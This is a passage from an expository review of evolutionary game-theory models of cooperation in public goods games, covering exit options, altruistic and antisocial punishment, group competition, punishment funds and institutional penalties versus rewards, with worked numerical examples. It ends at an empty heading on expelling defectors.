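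In the population with punishment only, constant punishment lowers the average payoff from 1.63 to about 1.40, because fines and the cost of imposing them take about 0.23 per person per game.

The change is not gradual, because at an exploration rate of about 20 per cent the compulsory game with punishment has two equilibria, one close to full cooperation and one close to full defection. Chance can move a finite population from one to the other, and the uncooperative equilibrium disappears only at higher rates. Traulsen and colleagues consider rates above 10 per cent reasonable for people, so real behaviour may fall in the range where both outcomes are possible. If so, the claim that compulsory enterprises end in defection is much weaker than the calculation for rare exploration suggests.

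### Competing groups

The models discussed so far assume a single population. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, modelled many competing groups and found that punishment could spread without an exit option. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, extended that model by adding an option not to participate.

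In both models there are 128 groups, and Shin and colleagues varied their size from 20 to 120 people. One group begins with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. Each simulated year then proceeds as follows:

1. Cooperators and punishers contribute to their own group's public good, but in 2 per cent of cases they defect by mistake.
2. Punishers fine everyone in their group who defected.
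3. Each person compares payoffs with someone else, usually from the same group but in 1 per cent of cases from another, and tends to copy higher earners.
4. Some groups are paired at random, at a rate of 1.5 per cent, and one takes over the other.
5. One per cent of people switch strategy at random.

The group with more contributors is more likely to win a contest. If 80 per cent contribute in one group and 20 per cent in the other, the first has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the shares are 30 and 20 per cent, its chance is 55 per cent.

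Everyone starts with an income of 1. Contributing to the public good costs 0.2, and if all contribute, each person gains 0.5 from it. A defector loses about 0.8 if everyone else in the group punishes, and a punisher loses about 0.2 by fining the others if they all defect. In a group of only punishers and defectors, punishers earn more than defectors once they make up over 40 per cent of the group.

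Competition between groups can maintain punishment because punishers are at only a small disadvantage in a group where defection is rare. If the only defection is the 2 per cent that happens by mistake, punishing lowers a person's income by 0.004, whereas a defector in a group without punishment gains 0.2 over a contributor. Occasional victories by cooperative groups can offset a disadvantage of 0.004 much more easily than one of 0.2. Group competition therefore also slows second-order free-riding, which exit does not.

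Shin and colleagues compared the compulsory and voluntary versions by averaging results from the last 1,000 of 2,000 simulated years over 100 runs. They varied the income from staying out between 0.8 and 1.3.

| Income from staying out | Groups of 20 to 60 | Groups of 80 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.8) | little or no change in cooperation | little or no change in cooperation |
| Middling (0.925) | less cooperation in the smallest groups, little change at 60 | more cooperation |
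| High (1.05) | much less cooperation | much less cooperation |

In large groups, cooperation was highest when the payoff for staying out was 0.95. When it was 1.05, few defectors remained, but most people had opted out. In smaller groups, no exit payoff produced more cooperation than the compulsory game. In the single-population model, by contrast, the option to exit made punishment far more successful.

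Shin and colleagues explain the pattern with three forces. First, when defectors leave, punishers have fewer people to fine, so their costs fall and they can spread. Second, when punishers leave, defectors pay fewer fines and can spread, which makes punishing more expensive for the punishers who stay. Third, competition between groups favours groups with many contributors. When staying out pays little, hardly anyone leaves, so the first two forces stay weak. When it pays a lot, both defectors and punishers leave, until too few contributors remain for group competition to have an effect.

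At a moderate income, the outcome depends on group size. About 20 per cent of people stay out whatever the group size, but in larger groups more of them would otherwise have defected. Exit reduces cooperation and defection by similar amounts in groups of 20, but in groups of 120 it reduces defection so much that cooperation increases. Shin and colleagues suspect that a profitable strategy takes longer to spread within a large group, so differences between groups last longer and contests between them have more effect. They did not test this explanation separately.

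Exit is also limited in this model because members of a group of defectors earn 1 each, so leaving for an income of 0.925 is no escape from ordinary defection. Hauert and colleagues required staying out to pay more than universal defection, but here exit helps only when it pays no more than that. At 0.925, people can still gain by leaving to escape punishment. In a group of punishers and defectors, defectors earn less than 0.925 once punishers exceed 25 per cent, and punishers earn less than 0.925 until they exceed 46 per cent, so both types do better by leaving when the share of punishers is between these two points.

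Staying out also doesn't raise the return on a contribution, because the value of the public good depends on contributors' share of the whole group, counting those who stay out. If everyone else stays out, a few contributors earn little more than 0.8 each. With an exit payoff of 0.925, contributors would have to make up a quarter of the group before they earned more than those who stay out. In the 2007 model, two volunteers who meet are enough. Exit therefore has a weak effect in these simulations partly because the restart mechanism is missing, and not only because groups compete.

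When groups competed, cooperation rose if people copied members of other groups less often, which keeps groups distinct. It generally fell when random switching became more common, whereas frequent random switching had rescued cooperation in the compulsory game without groups. Cooperation also fell when fines were smaller or absent, so group competition did not make punishment unnecessary.

### Neighbours

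A population can be divided into groups, or people can interact only with their neighbours. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* reports that interacting only with neighbours can solve second-order free-riding without an exit option, reputation or any other mechanism.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators benefit from fines that any punisher imposes, because everyone eventually meets everyone else. When individuals interact only with their neighbours, cooperators can end up next to defectors but far from punishers, with nobody to protect them. Punishers who live together can still hold off the defectors around them. Defectors may therefore displace cooperators before the cooperators can replace the punishers, which would remove the main weakness of punishment in the compulsory game.

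Moving away can serve as a limited form of exit in such a population. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), punishers could either leave their current place or stay and punish the defectors there. When the cost of punishing was high, punishers survived best with a moderate tendency to move.

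## Assumptions about leaving and about who may be punished

Exit helps punishment start in two steps. Non-participants first replace defectors, and a few contributors then replace the non-participants. Both steps depend on how a model defines leaving. The first step fails if defectors earn as much as non-participants or can fine anyone who leaves. The second fails if two volunteers are too few to produce anything, or if non-participants can fine those who restart the game.

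### Which enterprises fit the model

When the 2007 result appeared, Boyd and Mathew called it the first cogent explanation of how punishment could become established. But they listed three assumptions that must hold for punishers to spread, and gave examples of enterprises that do and do not meet them.

| Assumption | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay out get none of the benefit | Raiders who keep the cattle they steal | Warriors who defend a whole village |
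| Staying out pays more than universal defection | Hunters who eat small kills before returning to camp | Hunters who bring their kills to camp, where others scrounge |
| A few contributors earn as much per head as many | Sharing food to guard against shortfalls | Warfare, whale hunting, forts, irrigation works and roads |

Suppose first that the group cannot exclude anyone. In the running example, two people contribute, the pool grows to 6, and all five people offered the game receive 1.2, whether they joined or not. The contributors are left with 0.2 each, while the three who stayed out have 2.2 each, because they also have their own income of 1. Staying out is then a way of defecting that punishers don't fine, and contributors can no longer spread among people who stay out.

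The second assumption is that defectors give up something by joining. A hunter who slacks on a long expedition can't tend a garden at the same time. But if the hunters bring their kills home, a defector can stay in the garden all day and still ask for meat. Defectors then earn σ plus whatever they take from contributors, so a population of defectors earns 1, the same as a population of non-participants.

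Non-participants can now replace defectors only by drift, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25. A defector among cooperators also gets a higher payoff than before, which raises a lone defector's chance of taking over from 0.08 to about 0.22. With these values, the balance equations imply that the population consists of defectors about 62 per cent of the time and of contributors about 34 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected for contributors under drift alone. If universal defection gives a higher payoff than staying out, non-participants are even less likely to replace defectors.

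The third assumption is that two contributors are enough to restart cooperation. In the model, two contributors who meet earn 2 each, as much as they would in a full group of contributors. If the enterprise instead produces nothing unless at least three people contribute, two contributors who meet lose their contributions and end up with −1 each, while non-participants get 1. Contributors then earn more than non-participants only once they make up about 45 per cent of the population. The chance that contributors take over, starting from a single one, falls from 0.07 to well under one in a thousand, and nobody takes part more than 90 per cent of the time.

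That case is extreme, and milder economies of scale do little harm as long as two contributors who meet still earn clearly more than σ. But Boyd and Mathew point out that the ability to mobilise large groups for tasks such as war and irrigation distinguishes human cooperation from that of other mammals, and the model does not explain how punishment began in those cases.

Punishers establish themselves in a finite population even when each contribution benefits only the other participants, which makes defecting better than contributing in a group of any size. The restart requires only that a pair of contributors earn more than two people who stay at home. This answers the objection that the restart depends on small groups because contributors in a pair recover what they put in. It does not answer the objection about economies of scale.

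In an infinite population, the regular cycle ends if contributors get no return on their own contributions. If a share z of the population stays out, a defector's advantage over a cooperator averages 1 − z⁴ in groups of five, which is positive unless everyone stays out. Contributions therefore reappear only in bursts, after which the population goes back to non-participation. The punisher threshold also rises, from 31 to 42 per cent, because contributors lose their whole contribution.

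### Leaving a partner with nothing

In the standard model, a volunteer who finds no partner receives σ, the same payoff as someone who did not volunteer. This assumption is generous if people commit before they know whether others will join. A researcher who has reserved a year for a joint project may end up with nothing if the other researcher leaves.

Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) examined this kind of leaving in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*. They began with economist Justin Yifu Lin's 1990 theory about the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. Farmers had lost the right to leave their collectives, and Lin argued that this removed a disincentive to free-ride. Economists have disputed how much the loss of this right contributed to the famine. Shen and colleagues studied what a right to leave does in a simple game, without trying to settle that dispute.

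In the two-person game, two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earns b, which is between 1 and 2, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors also get nothing. A player who leaves gets σ, which is less than 1, and the partner gets nothing.

If a share x of a large population cooperates, the average payoffs are x for a cooperator, bx for a defector and σ for someone who leaves. If b = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, defectors always earn one and a half times as much as cooperators, so cooperation declines. Once fewer than 13 per cent cooperate, even defectors earn less than 0.2, and people do better by leaving. In the standard model, cooperators would then recover. Here, a cooperator among people who leave earns nothing, and cooperators would have to make up more than 20 per cent of the population to earn more than those who leave. Everyone ends up leaving as long as the payoff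 for leaving is positive, however small.

Exit still does half of its usual work, because it removes defectors. Something else has to make cooperation possible afterwards. Shen and colleagues found that repeated encounters or knowledge of people's reputations can do this in a well-mixed population. When people played only with four neighbours on a grid, clusters of cooperators could also survive:

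- If leaving paid more than about 0.52, everyone left.
- If it paid nothing or less, defectors took over unless b was below about 1.04.
- Between these values, cooperators, defectors and people who left usually coexisted by replacing one another in turn. Cooperators took over completely only in a small range.

In the middle range, making defection more tempting surprisingly increased the number of people who left, and at first they mainly replaced defectors. With an exit payoff of 0.46 and the temptation to defect, b, at its highest values (above about 1.9), defectors died out, which allowed the surviving cooperators to take over the whole population.

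In *Exit options sustain altruistic punishment and decrease the second-order free-riders*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) added punishers who give up 0.1 of their own payoff to reduce a defector's by 0.3. In a well-mixed population of 100 with b = 1.5, punishers prevailed at most 20 per cent of the time. Their share peaked at a low exit payoff and fell to zero as that payoff rose. Second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish, also benefited from the exit option because they could replace players who left.

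The fine in this example was too small to deter anyone. A defector who meets a punisher earns 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, more than the 1 that a cooperator earns. The table shows results for the same copying rule with an exit payoff of 0.2 and a larger fine, to check whether the poor result comes from the fine or from the kind of exit.

| Fine | Punishers' share without exit | Punishers' share with exit |
|---|---|---|
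| 0.3 | about 4% | about 17% |
| 1 | about 59% | about 58% |

When the fine is large enough to deter defection, punishers are just as common whether or not players can leave. In a two-person game, a punisher faces only one defector at a time, so punishers can spread without the option to leave if imposing the fine reduces their payoff only slightly. Exit makes a difference when the fine is weak, but punishers still remain a minority. The large advantage of combining punishment with the option to leave in the 2007 model does not appear in either row.

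In an infinite population, everyone leaves if the fine doesn't deter defection. If it does, the population ends up either with a mixture of punishers and cooperators or with everyone leaving, depending on where it started. Everyone leaving replaces everyone defecting as the bad outcome, but a rare punisher still can't move the population out of it. On a grid, punishers could coexist with defectors and people who left when b was above about 1.29 and leaving earned a small payoff. For some parameter values, the starting arrangement determined whether punishers or non-punishing cooperators survived alongside the defectors and leavers.

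### Helping or harming those who stay

People who leave a group can also affect those who stay. A patient who pays for private treatment shortens the queue at the public hospital, while an expert who leaves a study group takes knowledge away from the others. Both examples come from *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

Let e be the amount that each non-participant adds to the participants' pool, or takes from it if e is negative. If S of the N people take part and n of them contribute, each participant's share is [rcn + e(N − S)]/S. In the standard model, e = 0.

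Khatun and colleagues varied e and σ between −1 and 1 in a game without punishment, using the running example's group size and multiplier. Cooperation required a positive exit payoff and non-participants who did not harm participants. It was most common when e was small or zero.

Help from non-participants reduces contributions because defectors receive it too. Suppose σ = 0.4 and e = 0.9. In a population of defectors, people begin to leave because defectors earn nothing and non-participants earn something. But each departure raises the income of the remaining defectors, and they earn as much as non-participants once about a third of the population stays out. Groups become small enough for contributing to earn more than defecting only once 46 per cent stay out, so defectors and non-participants coexist without any cooperators.

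If e is smaller, all three strategies can coexist, and the population settles at a resting point instead of circling it. Everyone there still earns σ, as in the ordinary exit cycle, so the help raises nobody's payoff and only replaces contributions. With σ = 1, an e of 0.5 lowers the share of participants who contribute from a half to about a third.

Harm from non-participants prevents cooperation from restarting. With σ = 0.5 and e = −0.8, two contributors who meet among non-participants each lose 1.2 of the 2 they would otherwise earn, because three non-participants damage a pool that only two people share. Khatun and colleagues found that everyone eventually stayed out. When σ and e were both negative, the population ended up either with everyone defecting or with everyone staying out. Frequent exploration only slightly enlarged the range in which cooperation survived.

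Song and colleagues added punishers and calculated the results for a finite population with rare exploration. The fines, costs and multiplier are the same as in the running example, but payoffs influence copying more strongly, so punishers start from 86 per cent instead of 72.

| Exit payoff σ | Effect e of each non-participant | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Punishers 86% |
| 1 | 1 | Punishers 88% |
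| 1 | −1 | Non-participants 85%, punishers 13% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Punishers 86% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Defectors 100% |
| 0.5 | −1 | Punishers most common |

The fifth row shows how well-meaning non-participants can undermine cooperation. In a group of five where everyone else defects, a defector receives e/4 if one person stays out, 2e/3 if two do and 3e/2 if three do. Across these three groups and the one in which nobody stays out, a defector's payoffs total 2.42e, while someone who stays out each time receives 4σ. Non-participants therefore do better overall only if σ is greater than about 0.6e, so an exit payoff of 0.5 is too low when e = 1. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that punishers needed an exit payoff above 0.6.

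The result in the third row has the opposite cause. When e = −1, two contributors who meet earn only 0.5 each, half of what they would get by staying at home with σ = 1. They earn more than that only if a third contributor joins them. A lower exit payoff makes restarting easier, which is why punishers do well in the last row. The multiplier r matters for the same reason. With σ = 1, punishers prevail most of the time if r is at least 2 when non-participants have no effect, at least about 1.4 when each adds 1, and more than 3 when each takes away 1.

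If non-participants harm those who take part, punishment can survive even when the payoff for staying out, σ, is slightly negative, because the harm also falls on defectors. But across 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of parameter values, punishers almost never became common when σ was negative. A positive σ is still nearly necessary for punishers to become common, though far from sufficient.

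### When everyone may punish everyone

The most damaging objection is to the 2007 model's assumption that only contributors punish and only defectors receive fines. Experimenters have repeatedly seen people who contribute little punish those who contribute a lot, which researchers call *antisocial punishment*. Some of it is revenge for an earlier fine, but in several societies it is too common for revenge to explain.

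*The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed all restrictions on who may be punished. Each person contributes, defects or stays out, and decides separately for contributors, defectors and non-participants whether to fine them. Three actions combined with eight ways of punishing give 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the long-run result for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs and population values, assuming exploration is rare.

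| Permitted punishment | Average cooperation | Cooperation by drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 33% |
| Contributors may fine defectors | 87% | 50% |
| Everyone may fine everyone | 34% | 33% |

Punishment raises cooperation from 34 to 87 per cent under the usual restriction, but does not raise it without that restriction. With the full set of strategies, cooperation occurred less than half of the time in more than 98 per cent of the combinations. Contributors use eight of the 24 strategies, and these eight were played almost exactly a third of the time, as they would be under drift, when payoffs make no difference.

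Players still fined contributors 40 per cent of the time, defectors 41 per cent and non-participants 37 per cent. These fines protected each population in the exit cycle from the type most likely to replace it.

| Current population | Would normally lose to | Fine that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors | Contributors fine defectors |
| Defectors | Non-participants | Defectors fine non-participants |
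| Non-participants | Contributors | Non-participants fine contributors |

The original model allows only the first of these fines, which stops the cycle at cooperation. With all three, the cycle can also stop at defection or non-participation. If four defectors each fine a non-participant 1, that person ends up with 1 − 4 = −3 instead of 1, while most defectors never meet anyone to fine and earn close to nothing. People who stay out do better than these defectors only once they make up about 58 per cent of the population. Someone who volunteers among four non-participants who fine contributors is penalized in the same way.

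This protection lasts only until drift removes it. While everybody takes part, defectors who would fine a non-participant earn the same as defectors who would not, so the willingness to punish can drift away. Non-participants then take over, and the cycle continues. Punishing contributors are displaced in the same way. All three populations are about equally well protected, so each prevails roughly a third of the time.

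Stronger fines don't help cooperation when everyone can use them. Among the combinations in which people cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all combinations, and the multiplier was high. Rand and Nowak describe punishment itself as a tragedy of the commons, because everyone would be better off if nobody punished, but a group that stopped punishing would lose to one that fined its rivals.

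### Why sparing non-participants restores the result

*Leaving the loners alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012) still allows antisocial punishment, but people who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. Contributors and defectors can each punish contributors, defectors, both or neither, which gives eight strategies, and non-participation is the ninth. With this set, punishment again supports cooperation.

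The restriction removes the second and third fines in the table. Defectors cannot fine someone who has left, so a lone non-participant among them still earns 1 and spreads. Non-participants cannot fine the first volunteers, who can earn 2 each as soon as two of them meet. Contributors can still protect themselves by fining defectors.

Defectors can still fine contributors, but this does little to keep them dominant, because a lone contributor among defectors earns less than they do even without fines. Defectors lose their dominance because people leave the game, and they can't fine people for leaving. Whether antisocial punishment destroys cooperation therefore depends less on how much of it there is than on whether it can also target people outside the game.

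In their 2025 comparison, García and Traulsen calculated cooperation for various population and group sizes. Each fine reduced the payoffs of the punished player and the punisher by 1 each. When payoffs strongly influenced copying, the sets of four and nine strategies gave the same level of cooperation, but the set of 24 gave a different level. Even in the four-strategy model, allowing contributors, but no one else, to fine non-participants reduces cooperation because it makes it harder to return from non-participation.

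García and Traulsen defend the restriction with the example of a hunt. Someone who stayed at home didn't see who worked hard and who slacked, so they have no basis for punishing anyone. It is less clear whether the hunters can fine those who stayed at home, and García and Traulsen say this depends on the situation the game is meant to describe. People can't punish someone who has moved to another valley, but strikers can punish a worker who lives next door and refuses to join the strike, and the model with 24 strategies may describe that case better.

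Rand and Nowak found some evidence that people who prefer to stay out of a game are the ones who punish contributors. In the first of two online experiments, people who took a fixed payoff when a game was optional contributed less than others when it was compulsory. In the second, people who had opted out of an optional game punished high contributors more than others did in a later compulsory game with fines.

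But in both experiments the people who had opted out were taking part when their contributions and fines were measured, so the results show what such people do when they have to join, not whether they fine contributors from outside. Two later experiments did not confirm the pattern. In these, a more varied group of participants played optional and compulsory games, with and without punishment. Most antisocial punishment came from people who took part and contributed little, and those who opted out did not punish contributors to any significant degree. Punishment also worked better in the compulsory game.

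This evidence favours the nine strategies over the 24 only on the question of punishment by non-participants. It doesn't show that participants leave non-participants alone, which the model also requires. It also doesn't support the idea that making a game optional strengthens punishment among people already willing to punish.

Rand and Nowak found that in the compulsory game, where no one can leave, cooperation never did better than defection when all ways of punishing were allowed, and defectors who punished contributors were always the most common type. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players coordinate their punishment in a public goods game. Coordinated punishment of defectors could emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited how long it lasted, since defectors can coordinate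 too.

Models can also restrict when people punish instead of whom. *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (Ohdaira, 2026) lets cooperators, defectors and non-participants all punish, with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoff and the other person's. Ohdaira proposes this as a solution to antisocial punishment among people who interact on a network. If the fines fall on those who earn more, they will mostly hit defectors, because defectors earn the most in any group with contributors. However, the rule requires people to know one another's earnings and not to want to fine those who earn less.

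### Knowing who punishes

Reputation can affect who gets punished even when anyone may be punished. In the models above, people contribute or defect regardless of who else is in the group. Suppose instead that defectors are opportunists who contribute only when they recognise a punisher in their group.

In the running example, when a lone punisher is grouped with four opportunists who all recognise it, all five contribute and earn 2 each, and the punisher has nobody to fine. Most other opportunists are in groups without a punisher, where nobody contributes and everyone earns 0. So the punisher now has a large advantage from the start, whereas an unrecognised punisher among defectors earns −1.6.

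Recognition does not have to be perfect. If each opportunist recognises the punisher with probability q, the punisher's average payoff is

−1.6 + 3.6q.

There are four opportunists, and each one who contributes adds 0.6 to the punisher's share and saves the punisher a cost of 0.3. The punisher therefore does better than the average opportunist if q is above about 44 per cent.

The same knowledge makes antisocial punishment unprofitable. A defector who secretly fines four contributors takes 2.4 from the pool, pays 1.2 for the fines, and keeps 1.2. If the others know in advance about the fines and stop contributing, the defector gets nothing. Second-order free-riders also lose their advantage when opportunists are present, because opportunists contribute with people known to punish and defect on people known not to.

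This solution works in a compulsory game, so it doesn't explain why exit should matter. It relies on information about past behaviour, rather than exit, to help punishers, and it needs opportunists, who can change their behaviour once they see who is in the group. If opportunists disappear, a punisher's reputation no longer brings in extra contributions, and cooperators can again replace punishers by drift.

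## Central sanctions, entry fees and expulsion

In the models so far, each punisher decides alone whether to fine a defector and pays for it alone. Many communities instead pay for enforcement in advance, or charge everyone who joins and leave the fining to an authority. The freedom to stay out still matters under both arrangements, because it lets a voluntary punishment fund get started in a small population and reduces the penalties an authority needs. Those penalties are 1/N of what a compulsory enterprise needs, where N is the group size. If members can expel defectors at little loss to themselves, cooperation can start and last even when nobody is free to leave.

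### Paying for punishment before the game

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, compared individual punishment with punishment through a fund. A fund punisher contributes c to the joint enterprise and also pays G into the fund before the game begins. Each defector then loses B for every fund punisher in the group. Fund punishers owe G even when there is nobody to fine, much as taxpayers pay for a police force even when there is no crime.

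The example keeps N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, and sets the fines and the costs of both kinds of punishment to 0.7. Contributions benefit only the other participants, so contributors get back none of the 1 they put in. Among four defectors, a lone individual punisher earns −3.8 and a lone fund punisher −1.7. When everyone punishes, individual punishers earn 2 each and fund punishers only 1.3. Fund punishers therefore do better than individual punishers while defectors are common, but worse once defectors are gone.

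The table shows the long-run results for 100 people when exploration is rare and people always copy higher earners and never lower ones. The average payoffs follow from the shares of time.

| | Compulsory game | Voluntary game | Average payoff in the voluntary game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual punishment | defectors | punishers 94% | 1.94 |
| Fund that fines only defectors | defectors | fund punishers 14%, the other three strategies 29% each | 1.04 |
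| Fund that also fines non-payers | defectors | fund punishers 100% | 1.30 |

The fund in the second row fails because of second-order free-riding, which is more damaging here than under individual punishment. Cooperators can replace individual punishers only by drift. They earn 0.7 more than fund punishers in every game, however, so under this copying rule the first cooperator to appear among fund punishers takes over. A population of fund punishers is replaced after three explorers on average, compared with 300 for individual punishers.

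The remedy is to fine people who don't pay into the fund. They are easier to identify with a fund than with individual punishment, because everyone can see who has paid before the game starts, even if there are no defectors. With these fines, cooperators, defectors and people who stay out can't spread among fund punishers. A lone cooperator saves 0.7 but loses 2.8 in fines, a lone defector saves 1.7 but also loses 2.8, and someone who stays out earns 1 instead of 1.3.

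Fining non-payers doesn't help the fund get started in a compulsory game, where fund punishers earn more than defectors only once they make up about 61 per cent of the population. In the voluntary game, the fund can start among non-participants, where two fund punishers who meet earn 1.3 each. This requires

σ < (r − 1)c − G,

a stricter limit than for individual punishment, since the enterprise must now pay for the fund as well.

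Sigmund and colleagues conclude that a fund trades efficiency for stability. In the example, people could gain up to 1 over staying out, but they gain only 0.3 under the permanent regime of fund punishers. They gain almost the full amount under the less stable regime of individual punishers. When both kinds of punisher compete in the same population, individual punishers prevail about 95 per cent of the time if cooperators go unpunished. If the fund also fines non-payers, fund punishers take over completely, although everyone ends up poorer. In a laboratory test of this prediction, funds likewise emerged only when they also punished non-payers, but individual punishment lasted better than expected.

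A fund that fines non-payers also survives much more experimentation than individual punishment does. In these simulations, individual punishment breaks down at exploration rates of around one in 100, and most people stay out of the game. When the game is compulsory, frequent exploration can push a population of defectors towards fund punishment but can't keep it there.

### Funds in large populations

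In the voluntary game, the fund's success depends on chance, as does the success of individual punishers. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, analysed an infinite population in which the fund also fines cooperators. Cooperators, defectors and non-participants cycle endlessly, and a rare fund punisher earns less than they do by the amount it pays into the fund. Exit alone therefore can't establish the fund. The population keeps fund punishers only if it begins with enough of them, and otherwise stays in the cycle.

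They found that a second fund, for rewards, can make the transition possible. People who pay into it receive matching money from an outside donor. Everyone who contributes to the joint enterprise shares the rewards, and those who pay for punishment get an extra share. In the voluntary game, rewarders first spread by displacing non-participants. Fund punishers then spread because of their extra share, and once they are common they no longer need it, so the reward fund disappears. The same transition occurs in a compulsory game. Rewards can thus replace exit as the way out of defection, but only with an outside subsidy. The final state is stable only if the punishment fund fines cooperators.

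What each member pays to maintain a fund also depends on whether members share the cost. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, modelled a compulsory game in which sanctions require a minimum number of payers. Each payer contributes a fixed amount until that number is reached, and any further payers reduce everyone's share of the same total. If the fixed amount is 0.7 and a fifth of a large group must pay, each share falls to 0.14 when everybody pays. With r = 3 and c = 1, each person then earns 1.86, compared with 1.3 if everybody paid the full 0.7.

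This regime is stable if the fine for not paying exceeds 0.14 and the fine for defecting exceeds 1.14. The fines can be modest because they no longer have to grow with the number of punishers. Sharing the cost also makes a fund easier to keep and reduces the number of people needed to establish one. But a population of defectors is still stable, however large the fines, because one payer can't set up the institution alone.

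Results for people who interact only with their neighbours differ on whether a punishment fund must fine people who don't pay into it. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) reports that spatial patterns can allow fund punishers to survive without such fines. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) concludes instead that a fund lasts only if the fines are large enough to stop non-payers from prevailing.

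### An authority that charges at the entrance

Second-order free-riding is impossible if everyone has to pay before joining. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, assume that an authority already exists and collects a fee g from each participant. People who stay out pay nothing and earn 0. The fee lowers the payoff from joining relative to staying out by g, just as giving g to everyone who stays out would, so it is equivalent to an exit payoff.

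The authority has a penalty budget of I per participant. In a group of m participants, the defectors split a total penalty of mI equally. In a group of five, a lone defector loses 5I, while five defectors lose I each. Contributions again benefit only the others, so a defector saves c.

Consider first the compulsory game, with N participants in every group. A lone defector among contributors loses NI, so contributors can keep defectors out if

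I > c/N.

In a group where everyone defects, a player who starts contributing gives up c and avoids a penalty of only I. Contributing can therefore spread from nothing only if

I > c.

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on how many people contribute at the start. If a share x of the population contributes, the average penalty for a defector is

I(1 + x + x² + … + x^(N−1)).

The sum in brackets is 1 when nobody contributes and N when everyone does, which gives the two thresholds again. With N = 5 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 1. For I = 0.25, contributing does better once the sum exceeds 4, which happens when x is above 89 per cent. The table gives the results for other budgets, with r = 3 and g = 0.5.

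| Penalty budget I | Contributors needed at the start, compulsory game | Long-run outcome, voluntary game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | no number is enough | nearly everyone stays out |
| 0.25 | 89% | everyone contributes |
| 0.5 | 52% | everyone contributes |
| 0.7 | 30% | everyone contributes |
| 1.2 | none | everyone contributes |

In the voluntary game, a population of defectors doesn't last. At I = 0.25, each defector loses 0.5 in fees and 0.25 in penalties, so people begin to stay out. Once hardly anyone takes part, a few newcomers determine the proportion of participants who contribute. If nearly all of them happen to contribute, they earn up to 1.5 each, and others join and copy them.

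The early stages are risky because penalties are weak in small groups. A lone defector loses 0.5 in a pair, 0.75 in a group of three and 1 in a group of four. The penalty exceeds the saving of 1 only in a full group of five, where it is 1.25. Contributors therefore have to fill the groups before defectors become common. If they do, defectors can't return. Otherwise, the population goes back to staying out and the process restarts. With a budget above 0.5, defecting against a contributor is unprofitable even in a pair, so cooperation can restart with more defectors present.

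Exit thus breaks up the established majority of defectors here, and occasional random changes in behaviour then let the population start again with a new mixture. In the ordinary exit cycle, by contrast, exit makes contributing profitable in small groups.

The minimum budget falls from c per person in the compulsory game to c/N in the voluntary one. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.2, and in groups of 50 it would fall to 0.02. The budget is smaller in the voluntary game because the authority only has to deter the first defector in a group of contributors, whereas in the compulsory game it has to deter a whole group of defectors at once.

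Participants may also have to finance the penalties, so Sasaki and colleagues examined a version in which the entry fee rises to g + I. At the lowest sufficient budget, everyone who contributes in the voluntary game earns 2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A compulsory game needs a budget of 1 to escape from defection, which leaves its members with 0.5. In the voluntary game, a larger budget than necessary reduces earnings, although a budget just above the minimum can mean a long period of large swings before cooperation takes hold.

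The result holds in several other versions, including ones that return part of each contribution to the contributor, cap individual penalties or punish one defector chosen at random. In all of them, the expected penalty falls as the number of defectors rises. If the authority could take more than c from every defector, however many there were, the compulsory game would already lead to full cooperation and exit would add nothing.

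The model leaves out how the authority came to exist and why it doesn't abuse its power. It also rules out antisocial punishment. Sasaki and colleagues have in mind enterprises that people can join freely but whose rules then bind them, such as guilds, clubs and firms with enforceable contracts.

### Rewards instead of penalties

An authority could instead spend the same budget on rewarding contributors. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, classified all the possible outcomes for both rewards and punishments and found that the option to leave makes little difference when the incentive is a reward.

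A lone contributor in a group of five receives the whole reward of 5I, while five contributors receive I each. The thresholds are again c/N and c, but their effects differ. When I exceeds c/N, a person gains by contributing if nobody else in the group does, but the last defector gains by contributing only when I exceeds c. Between the thresholds, the population settles at a stable mixture of contributors and defectors. With N = 5 and c = 1, 11 per cent contribute when I is 0.25, 48 per cent when it is 0.5 and 70 per cent when it is 0.7.

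Rewards already prevent universal defection in the compulsory game, so exit isn't needed to escape it. Exit can even end the cooperation that rewards sustain. At a budget of 0.25, participants earn 3 × 0.11 from other people's contributions and pay a fee of 0.5, which leaves them with about −0.17. If they can stay out, they do, and their income rises to 0. In the example, people stay out for budgets between 0.2 and about 0.28. Above that range, they take part and reach the same mixture as in the compulsory game. Full cooperation requires a budget of at least 1 with or without exit.

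Penalties can therefore achieve full cooperation with a fifth of the budget that rewards need, if people may stay out. But participants don't necessarily lose more under the larger budget, because rewards go back to the people who paid for them. If participants finance a reward budget of 1 themselves, each pays 1.5 to enter and gets 1 back, and if everyone contributes, each earns 1.5, slightly more than the 1.3 under penalties. This assumes that the authority can collect and return the money at no cost.

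### Expelling defectors

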